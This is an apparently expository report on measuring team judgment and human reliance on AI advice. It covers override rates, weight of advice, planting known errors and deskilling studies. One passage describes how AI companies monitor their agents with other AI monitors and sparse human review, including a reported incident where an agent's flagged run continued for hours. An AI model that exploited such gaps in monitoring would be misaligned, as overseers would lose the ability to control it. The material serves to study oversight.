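An exercise can supplement the survey by measuring what people do. Three of the experiments Esser reviewed gave each member some facts that nobody else had, so that an observer could count how many came up in discussion. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses such a task, called a hidden profile, to test language models that follow a group's conversation and intervene in how it decides without supplying the answer. An organization could run the exercise with and without its own AI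 assistant, though people may speak more freely about an invented case than about their boss's plan.

### Psychological safety and voice

Psychological safety is the shared belief that members of a team can admit a mistake, ask for help or raise a problem without suffering for it. Amy Edmondson, who studied medication errors in hospital units, published a seven-question scale to measure it in 1999. *Psychological Safety Coaching*, an exercise for a 2026 course, reproduces a version with answers from 1 to 5 and statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team".

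Edmondson's psychological safety scale has a better record than the groupthink questionnaires, probably because it measures one belief that people can report directly. Her 1999 study covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company, and the scale had an alpha of 0.82. Teams with higher scores did more to learn, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of this tended to perform better. In 2017 Lance Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples and found that psychological safety was associated with sharing information, learning and performance. These are correlations, and success may also make a team feel safer.

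Longer surveys cover more of the working environment. *Psychological Safety Culture Survey* (Sexton, 2025) describes a Duke Health survey with separate scales for teamwork, safety climate, readiness to improve quality, and local leadership.

Employee voice means speaking up with suggestions or concerns. Linn Van Dyne and Jeffrey LePine's 1998 scale measures it with six statements that employees, their colleagues and their supervisors can all rate. The ratings helped to predict supervisors' assessments of performance six months later. Having several raters helps because a manager who discourages objections may hear few and conclude that the staff have none.

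Averages can mislead on any of these scales. If four members of a team answer 5 and four answer 1, the average of 3 describes none of them, so a report should include the spread. A high score shows only that people feel able to object, and they may have no objections to raise if they all believe the same mistaken forecast.

### Scoring the discussion itself

Surveys depend on memory and candour, but many teams now leave a written record of their discussions. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) analysed comments from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, in which volunteers worked alone or in teams of 12 to 15. Teams in which a larger share of members commented on a typical question made more accurate forecasts, up to about 40 percent of members.

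The most successful teams also spread the work more evenly. Their most active member usually wrote three to six times as many comments as the average member. In other teams, the most active member wrote at least eight times as many on about half the questions. The tournament had formed the most successful teams from the previous year's best forecasters, so talent and enthusiasm explain part of the difference. But forecasters who barely qualified for such a team did better the next year than those who narrowly missed out, which suggests that teamwork helped too.

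A company could calculate the same figures from its message logs. Unlike the groupthink questionnaires, the tournament linked these figures to forecasts with known outcomes. However, the volunteers used pseudonyms and had no boss, whereas the person who writes the most in a company may be the project manager.

Language models can also rate what people say. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) adapts the Discourse Quality Index, which researchers developed for political debates. A model rates each message in an online discussion on seven criteria, such as how well the writer justifies a position, whether they respect counterarguments and whether they try to build consensus. The experiment paid a bonus to the participants who wrote most, so its engagement scores are a poor benchmark for an ordinary meeting.

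In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (Alshaikh, Santana and colleagues, 2026), three models sorted 116 quotations from online forums for software developers into Edmondson's categories of speaking up. The models' agreement with the human coders, measured by kappa, was only 0.33 to 0.44.

| Category | Human coders | Three models, without examples |
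|---|---|---|
| Expressing concerns | 50 | 32 to 37 |
| Sharing negative feedback | 4 | 19 to 21 |

A manager who relied on these models would think that staff gave about five times as much negative feedback as they did. Giving the models examples of each category helped only slightly. More capable models may do better, but the categories overlap, since a concern about a colleague's plan can also be negative feedback. If a company keeps the same model and instructions, the model's errors may stay roughly constant, so the trend may still be useful. If it replaces the model, it has to score the old transcripts again.

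Unanimous agreement is hard to score because a member who stops arguing may have changed their mind or just given up. An organization that tracks agreement should decide who counts as agreeing before it looks at the results. It should also be wary of estimating agreement from discussions simulated by language models. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models replaying people's discussions made them look more unanimous than they were.

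### Agreement that comes from a shared tool

Suppose six managers privately ask the same AI system whether to buy a supplier. It recommends the purchase, and they approve it in a relaxed ten-minute meeting. Nobody criticises a doubter or suppresses an objection, so the team would get the best possible score on Choi and Kim's questions about concurrence seeking. It might also score well on psychological safety. The questions cover pressure from colleagues and leaders, which was absent here.

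Experiments suggest that AI changes how teams think. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, report two randomized experiments in which exposure to AI affected teammates' shared language, what they paid attention to, their common understanding of the task and their social cohesion. A company could look for the effect on language by checking whether phrases from an AI's answer reappear in the next meeting.

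In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced balanced solutions. That may well be an improvement, but the difference also gave each department a reason to question the other's proposals.

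No groupthink scale in the published research appears to ask whether members consulted the same system. An organization could add questions such as these, preferably before the meeting for the first two and after it for the third:

| What to find out | Question |
|---|---|
| Whether members share a source | Did you ask an AI about this decision, and if so, which one? |
| Whether the AI changed their view | What did you think before you read its answer? |
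| Whether the AI ended the argument | Did anyone answer an objection by citing an AI? |

These questions would need testing like any others. The company could compare the answers to the first question with its usage logs, since people may forget or prefer not to admit that they consulted the AI. It could also check whether members who consulted the same system agree more often on decisions of similar difficulty than those who didn't.

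The closest existing instrument measures individuals. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a 13-question scale of how far people verify AI answers, understand how the models fail and reflect on relying on them. The scale was developed in six studies with 1,341 participants. People with higher scores checked answers more often and in more ways, and they were better at telling true claims from false ones in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. That link to behaviour is stronger evidence than most groupthink questionnaires have. But a group of careful people can all verify the facts in an AI answer and still miss an option it left out.

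Agreeable AI systems might also strengthen a view that the whole group already holds, though the evidence so far is mildly reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that AI advice made people's choices more alike, but its 1,500 participants seem to have allowed for the AI's flattery on average. More flattering answers still influenced them.

That experiment tested individual choices, not meetings. If six managers who already favour the purchase each get an encouraging answer from the AI, each may present it to the others as further support. The managers could avoid this by agreeing on a neutral question, asking the AI once and showing everyone the answer, so that they count it as one opinion instead of six.

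## Measuring reliance on AI advice

A questionnaire can reveal that an AI changed a manager's mind only if the manager noticed, so records are more dependable. An organization can compare the AI's recommendation with the person's decision and, if it planned ahead, with what the person thought before seeing the recommendation. Many organizations will have only the recommendation and the decision, which are enough to measure how much people rely on the AI but not whether that reliance is sensible.

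### Agreement and overrides

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's answer. It is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because two judges who are usually right will usually agree. The bank's officers (right on 80 percent of applications) and its AI (right on 92 percent) would agree about 75 percent of the time even if the officers never saw the AI's answers and their mistakes were unrelated. Ibrahim and colleagues also object that agreement doesn't distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who already held the same view. If agreement rises from 75 to 95 percent after the bank buys the system, the officers have probably moved towards the AI's answers, but that change may be justified.

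The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that people reject. It does not measure whether they were right to reject them, though a manager may find overrides reassuring as evidence that people are willing to contradict the AI. In the table, three reviewers each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases, of which the AI gets 950 right. Ruth finds and overrides the 50 wrong answers. Omar overrides 50 answers at random. Lena accepts every answer without reading it.

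| | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers overridden | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 50 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 100% | 90.5% | 95% |

Ruth and Omar both have an override rate of 5 percent, but Omar does more harm than Lena. A minimum override rate would not help, because Omar would meet it.

Suppose two reviewers, Ruth and Omar, each review 1,000 AI answers and override 50. Their manager can tell them apart by checking only the overrides, since Ruth was right to override the AI every time and Omar about one time in twenty. To estimate how many errors each reviewer missed, the manager also needs to check a random sample of the answers they accepted. About 5% of the answers Omar accepted will be wrong, and none of the answers Ruth accepted will be.

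The best possible override rate also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the supplier improves the system until it is right 98 percent of the time, Ruth's rate will fall from 5 to 2 percent even though she is as careful as before. A manager who sees only the trend might conclude that she has stopped paying attention.

### Time per case

Software can usually log how long a reviewer keeps a case open. If a loan file takes ten minutes to read and an officer approves the AI's recommendation after 40 seconds, the officer did not read the file. A long time is much weaker evidence that the officer did read it, because the file may have been open while the officer did something else.

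Average review times are also ambiguous. A fall from nine minutes to two could mean that officers have stopped reading, or that the AI's summary helps them find the important figures faster. The variation in time between cases is more informative. An officer who is assessing the files will spend longer on a company with complicated accounts than on a simple renewal, so one who spends two minutes on every file is probably clicking through. Experienced officers work quickly, so the fairest comparison is with the same officer's earlier times on similar files.

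### How far people move towards the advice

Many judgments are numbers, such as a price or a repair cost, and people can move part of the way towards the AI's figure. The weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

An insurance adjuster who first estimates $80,000, sees the AI's $110,000 and settles on $95,000 has moved halfway to the AI's figure, which is a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it scores 1. The five adjusters in the noise audit example, whose final estimates were between $108,000 and $112,000, had an average weight of 0.92. Only one of them gave exactly the AI's figure, so their agreement rate would have been 20 percent. A manager looking only at that rate would have missed how much they had deferred to the AI.

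The weight does not measure whether an adjuster was right to move toward the AI's estimate. The repair in that example cost $100,000, so the adjuster who started at $80,000 would have been right with a weight of about 0.67, while the one who started at $105,000 should have moved away from the AI's estimate.

The measure is also unreliable when the initial estimate is close to the AI's. If the AI suggests $110,000, an adjuster who starts at $109,000, rereads the file and settles on $105,000 gets a weight of −4. If the initial estimate and the AI's are identical, the formula divides by zero. Reporting the median instead of the average reduces the effect of extreme weights. An organization can also leave out cases in which the two estimates started within a few percent of each other, as long as it sets the limit before it looks at the results.

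### Recording a judgment before the advice

Calculating the weight of advice requires a person's initial estimate, and measuring reliance in yes-or-no decisions likewise requires their initial judgment. For example, two banks might use the same AI, which is wrong on 80 of 1,000 applications, and the officers at each bank might accept 40 of those wrong answers. At one bank, the officers would have judged all 80 correctly on their own, so the AI's advice caused 40 errors. At the other, they would have got the same 40 wrong without the AI, so its advice caused none. The final decisions are the same at both banks, and only a record of the officers' initial judgments can show the difference.

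With that record, the organization can concentrate on the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed.

| Person's first judgment | AI's answer | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed correction |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct refusal |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Misled |

It can then compute two rates:

correct-switch rate = correct switches ÷ (correct switches + missed corrections)

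correct-refusal rate = correct refusals ÷ (correct refusals + misled)

The correct-switch rate and the correct-refusal rate are useful only together. Lena, who accepts all of the AI's advice, has a correct-switch rate of 100 percent and a correct-refusal rate of 0, while a colleague who never takes its advice has 0 and 100 percent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice. About half of them used this pair of rates, under the names "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". In 20 of the 22, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

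Other papers define over-reliance and under-reliance differently, and the choice of denominator can change the figures a great deal. Suppose people initially disagree with the AI 210 times when it is right and 130 times when it is wrong, and they switch to the wrong answer in 26 of those 130 cases. The AI misled them in 20 percent of the cases in which it could have. But Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as a share of all disagreements, which gives 26 out of 340, or about 8 percent. The appendix to their review also swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice. An organization should therefore write out its formula next to every figure it reports.

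Officers have to make their first judgment before they see the AI's advice, because people who have seen a plausible answer can't reliably reconstruct what they would have thought without it. The easiest method is for the software to hide the AI's answer until the officer has saved their own. This takes up the time that the AI was supposed to save, so a large lender might ask for first judgments on one file in twenty, chosen at random. Few of these files are useful, however. Of 1,000 such files at the bank, the officers would be wrong and the AI right on about 184, and the officers right and the AI wrong on only about 64. With 64 cases, the margin of error on the correct-refusal rate is up to 12 percentage points either way.

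Asking people for a judgment before they see the AI's advice may also change how they use it. Someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it, and someone who has thought the case through may notice a mistake in the AI's reasoning. Measurements from the sampled files may therefore not apply to the other 95% of files.

Random assignment avoids both problems. The organization randomly assigns people to two groups, gives both groups the same cases, and shows the AI's answers to only one. If 40 percent of the people who don't see the AI's answer disagree with it, compared with 25 percent of those who do, then about 15 of every 40 people who would have disagreed, or 38 percent, adopted its advice. The organization can estimate both rates for the group as a whole by calculating this separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, but this method can't identify an individual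 who accepts everything.

### What ten experiments found

The best evidence on these rates comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets containing 41,809 yes-or-no judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer, doctors assessed growths found during colonoscopies, and members of the public tried to spot fake videos, false headlines and invented hotel reviews. The AIs were right 77 percent of the time.

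People disagreed with the AI on about a third of the cases. In 21 percent of all cases, they disagreed with a right answer, and they switched to it in only 34 percent of those. In another 13 percent, they disagreed with a wrong answer, and they kept their own in 80 percent of those. In every 1,000 cases, therefore, people missed about 139 chances to correct a mistake and made about 26 new mistakes by switching to the AI's wrong answer. Under-reliance led to more errors here than over-reliance, even though most warnings about AI are about relying on it too much.

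The 80 percent sounds like vigilance, but these people also rejected 66 percent of the right answers that contradicted them. They mostly kept their own view whatever the AI advised. Berger and colleagues separate the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general tendency to accept advice, using a method from signal detection theory:

discrimination = z(share of right advice adopted) − z(share of wrong advice adopted)

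Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and lower shares become negative. The averages of 34 and 20 percent become −0.41 and −0.84, and the difference, 0.43, is the score. Somebody who cannot tell good advice from bad scores 0, as Omar would, since he accepts 95 percent of both. A score of 0.43 is only a little better, equivalent to picking the good advice about 62 percent of the time when shown one good piece and one bad. An organization can't fix low scores by telling staff to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, because that changes how much advice they accept but not how well they tell good advice from bad.

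The study also tested the hybrid confirmation tree, which doesn't depend on people's ability to judge advice because a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71 percent of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice directly. Weak performers gained the most, 8 points, while the strongest gained about 2.

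When the AI was wrong, however, the method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people advice. The second person rejected the wrong answer only 47 percent of the time, because people tend to get the same cases wrong as an AI does. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. On these figures, that advantage would disappear if the AI's accuracy fell to about 53 percent. The method also required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

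Explaining the AI's answer didn't reliably help people use it. Four of the datasets included versions in which the AI gave reasons, for example by highlighting the words that had influenced it. Separate judgments were still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, and the dermatologists did no better with explanations than with advice alone. Separate judgments were less accurate in three comparisons, all involving the fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right about those reviews only 51 percent of the time, so their judgments added almost nothing to the AI's. The AI was right 87 percent of the time, so people could have matched or beaten the separate-judgment method just by accepting the AI's advice more often.

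These experiments used old AI systems. The system that judged hotel reviews counted words, the one that predicted rearrests was a simple statistical formula that was right 67 percent of the time, and the only chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, judged 52 percent of the headlines correctly when its "unsure" answers counted as wrong. Participants therefore had some reason to doubt them. Most of the systems also gave only a verdict or a probability, whereas a current model can respond to people's doubts in fluent prose. People may therefore adopt far more of its right answers, and more of its wrong ones too. These participants resisted four wrong answers in five, but an organization should not assume that its staff will do the same.

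The wider literature has similar limits. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or online workers, seven used a simulated AI, and most measured a single session. Few can show how a professional's reliance changes over months of working with the same system, which is what an organization most needs to know.

### Long answers and conversations

All these measures assume that the AI gives one answer, which a person accepts or rejects. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a lawyer who spends an hour drafting a contract with a chatbot may adopt the structure it suggests, reject one of its clauses, and rely on one of its factual claims without noticing. A person may also accept the AI's argument but not its recommendation, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as reliance.

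One proposed measure of reliance is how much of the AI's draft survives in the final version, judged by counting the edits or comparing the meaning of each paragraph. Neither method shows whether the person checked the text. Another proposal is to record how the conversation develops, since an early suggestion may steer everything that follows.

They also propose judging reliance by results. People over-relied if they relied on the AI and did not reach their goal. They under-relied if they didn't use the AI and using it was the only way they would have reached their goal. This definition is practical when nobody can say which answer was correct. However, it builds in outcome bias, because relying on AI for a contract would count as over-reliance if the contract ended in a lawsuit, even if it had been checked well.

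A simpler approach is to have the lawyer make an initial judgment before opening the chatbot, by writing two or three sentences on what the contract must achieve and where the main risk lies. A colleague can later compare this note with the final draft and ask about any change. The note takes only a few minutes and preserves the most important part of the lawyer's judgment.

### Planting known errors

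Every rate described so far requires the organization to know when the AI was wrong. In much work, people find out only by accident, if at all. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an American appeal in which a lawyer had unknowingly cited invented court cases and the trial court had relied on them in its order. The appeal court discovered the mistake and cancelled the order. Like the West Midlands case, this shows that qualified people miss errors, but it doesn't show how often they do.

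Seeding a known number of errors lets an organization measure what share its reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to measure how often its officers notice them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not, and face sanctions if they refuse. With AI output, an organization can insert errors into the normal flow of work, such as a wrong figure in a summary or a source that doesn't support its claim. It can then count how many of them reviewers report and remove the rest before they do any harm.

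The catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, is very imprecise when there are few errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent. A manager therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers miss a fifth of all errors or almost two thirds.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% margin of error |
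|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

Comparing two years requires even more planted errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, an organization needs to plant about 95 errors in each year. A large insurer could easily spread that many over twelve months, but a small policy team would have to pool several years or accept a rough answer.

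The catch rate should also be reported with the false alarm rate, the share of correct work that reviewers wrongly report as faulty. Otherwise, a reviewer who queries every paragraph would get a perfect score without telling correct work from faulty work. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several leading models and two commercial review tools to find them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better judgment and how much from flagging more passages.

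The checkers in that test were AIs, but its results are useful for planning a test of people. Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page prompts a reader to check. A test that planted only wrong numbers and false citations could therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, omissions were also more common than inventions in AI summaries of clinical notes (3.45 percent of cases compared with 1.47 percent).

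Errors this rare are also hard to test for realistically. A doctor who reads 20 such summaries a day would come across a fabrication only about once every three or four working days. If the hospital plants an error in every tenth summary, the doctor will soon expect errors and may read more carefully. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting errors at close to their natural rate gives more realistic results, but collecting enough of them takes much longer.

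It also matters where the errors are planted. The leading AI companies use other AI systems to monitor their AI agents' work, and people examine only a small part of what the monitors report. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01 percent of agents' activity. At Anthropic, the monitors report roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people examine about 50 of them. Suppose a company plants 100 errors in its agents' work. If the monitors pass 30 of them to human reviewers, who recognise 24, the reviewers have caught 80 percent of the errors they saw, but the company has caught only 24 percent of the total. Planting errors only among the cases that reach the reviewers would measure the first rate and leave out most of the errors the company misses.

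Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, found that outside testers had planted failures to check automated monitors, but nobody had published a similar test of the people who back up those monitors. The same gap exists in other fields. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test with a sample of ten, in which expert reviewers accepted deliberately false reports about cyber threats as often as real ones.

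Pistillo and colleagues would also plant flawed proposals among the major decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model, and count how many the executives reject. This would measure judgment that click logs can't capture. But a company makes few such decisions, and an executive who has rejected one fake proposal may be suspicious of the next real one.

The speed of a response is also worth recording, because a catch rate would count even a slow response as a success. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system reported an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started to examine it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

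### Do people say that they check?

Planting errors takes a lot of work, so some organizations will instead ask staff how often they check the AI's output. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, about two thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The real share may well be higher, since people tend to overstate their diligence.

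But that figure counts everyone who has ever skipped a check, including those who had an AI tidy up an email and had no need to check it. It would be more useful to ask people about the last AI output they used in a decision, including what it was for and which parts they checked against another source. The company could then compare the answers with its logs of which documents people opened. If 80 percent say they checked their sources but the logs show that 30 percent opened one, the survey has measured what staff think they should do.

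### The European duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act will require providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organizations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act specifically mentions the danger of automatically relying on a system's output.

The duty does not apply yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the EU has postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems in areas that the act lists, such as recruitment and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in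 preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also relaxed a duty that already applied, so organizations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and need only take measures to support their learning.

The act doesn't set a catch rate or any other number for judging whether oversight is effective. A hospital might appoint a trained overseer for each of its systems and still not know whether the overseers notice one error in ten or nine in ten. The delay gives it time to find out. If it planted 50 errors a year from the start of 2027, it would have close to 80 results by August 2028.

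## Testing people with the AI withheld

To learn how well its doctors diagnose patients on their own, a hospital has to withhold its AI in some cases and score the doctors' work. Planting errors in the AI's output only shows how often doctors notice them. The scores from the withheld cases give the hospital an unaided baseline, which is the performance of the same people on comparable work without the AI. If the hospital has decided that diagnosing without the AI is a skill worth keeping, it can compare this baseline with those of earlier years and with the doctors' performance when they have the AI.

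### One case in ten

In *How does your organization know it's wrong*, Johnson suggests withholding the AI from a random sample of the work, perhaps one case in ten. Software should choose the cases, because people would probably pick easy ones. The organization then scores the unaided decisions against what turned out to be true and tracks the average score over time.

Suppose the bank receives 3,000 loan applications a year, assigns one officer to each, and withholds the AI on 300 of them. If the officers used to be right 80 percent of the time on their own, one year of unaided files is just enough to detect a fall to 70 percent. That takes about 290 decisions in each period compared, at the usual statistical power and significance level. Detecting a fall to 75 percent takes about 1,090 decisions in each period, or nearly four years of files. If the bank has ten officers, each decides only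 about 30 unaided files a year, and the margin of error on one officer's score is about 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide for the baseline to measure individual officers.

A falling baseline doesn't prove that the AI caused the decline, because the applications may have become harder. To check this, the bank could give the AI to a random half of its branches in January and to the rest a year later. If officers in the first half do worse on unaided files in December than officers in the second half, harder applications can't explain the difference, because both halves face the same economy. The random choice matters because branches that volunteer first may differ from the others in ways unrelated to AI.

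### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that unaided skill can fall comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The clinics switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors regularly worked without it.

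In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors performing colonoscopies found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without the AI. The confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

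Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests other explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He points out that the clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were rushing. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

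The mix of patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to treat people from the waiting list. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though they could not adjust for every possible difference between the two groups.

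Even on days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than before the clinics had any AI. Either the doctors' skill had fallen so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as a change in workload or patients, had lowered detection in the second period.

Another objection, from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that a real loss of skill should also have reduced the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, which did not fall significantly. That result doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because the study was too small to show whether the fall it did find was due to chance. The number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change, but these are rare.

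Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

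| | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days.

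A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital that used AI in half of its examination rooms throughout. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, warns that the study covered one hospital and that its team included developers of the AI. Doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

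This type of AI may be only a mild test of dependence, because doctors who use it still steer the camera and inspect the bowel. An analyst who asks a chatbot to write a whole report may get much less practice.

### When withholding help is wrong

The bank's AI judges 12 more applications per hundred correctly than its officers do, so withholding it on 300 files a year causes about 36 more mistakes. Recording each officer's first judgment before showing them the AI's answer would avoid most of these mistakes, but officers who know they will see the answer may try less hard.

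In medicine, withholding AI can do much more harm. If real emergency patients were like the simulated ones in Microsoft's study, withholding its diagnostic system from a hundred of them would lead to about 33 more wrong diagnoses. A hospital could not justify that just to measure its staff. The harm is less clear in colonoscopy. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues note that several randomized trials found AI improved detection, while many observational studies found no benefit. Withholding AI is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps, so it will become harder to defend as AI improves.

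Hospitals can instead test their doctors on old scans with a known diagnosis, as in a noise audit. One of the letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), recommends that hospitals separately audit performance with and without AI and schedule "AI-off practice", in routine work or in simulation.

Airlines offer a precedent, because autopilots have long done much of the flying. American regulations require airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator, including at low speed and during departures and arrivals. Since 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. The simulator lets an instructor watch a pilot handle a dangerous situation without risking passengers, and flying by hand on ordinary flights keeps the pilot in practice when a small mistake is easy to correct.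 A hospital could similarly test doctors without AI on simulated cases, and let them practise without it on patients for whom it adds little.

### Randomized trials of skill after using AI

In a typical trial, researchers let a random half of the participants use AI for a task and then test everybody without it. Fan (2026) reviews the evidence in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and finds results ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive.

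In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with a GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI but 17 percent worse in a later exam. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice by 127 percent and caused no detectable harm in the exam. In another trial, with 120 participants, chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later.

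In the trial closest to office work, 52 software developers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that AI impaired their understanding, code reading and debugging without making them significantly faster. According to InfoQ (2026), developers who used AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz. Those who asked it about concepts scored at least 65 percent, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so the weaker ones may have been more likely to have it write the code.

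Other trials found no harm. Fan describes one with 117 participants in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence that using AI harmed adults' later unaided work, and it found a modest gain for those with less education.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) report the clearest positive result, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it, and let some use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading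 and searching for information.

Both groups spent about the same total time on the task, which may explain why the result was so favourable. An employee who finishes a report in half the time usually starts the next one instead of reading more about the first. An organization can therefore expect a similar gain only if it lets staff use some of the saved time to learn.

Most of these trials tested people who were learning something new, so they provide little evidence about whether experts lose skills they already have. Contractor and Reyes cite one exception, a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Most of the trials were also short. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that lasted several weeks. People's accuracy before they received AI help in each session did not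 detectably improve, while their accuracy on new questions immediately after using it fell from week to week. An organization should therefore test people at the same point in the working day each time, since a test just after they have used the AI may give a lower score.

### Lost skill, missing skill and lost willingness

A low unaided score can mean that an experienced officer has lost a skill, that a junior officer never acquired it, or that someone who has the skill no longer makes the effort. Each problem needs a different remedy, so a test that can tell them apart is more useful.

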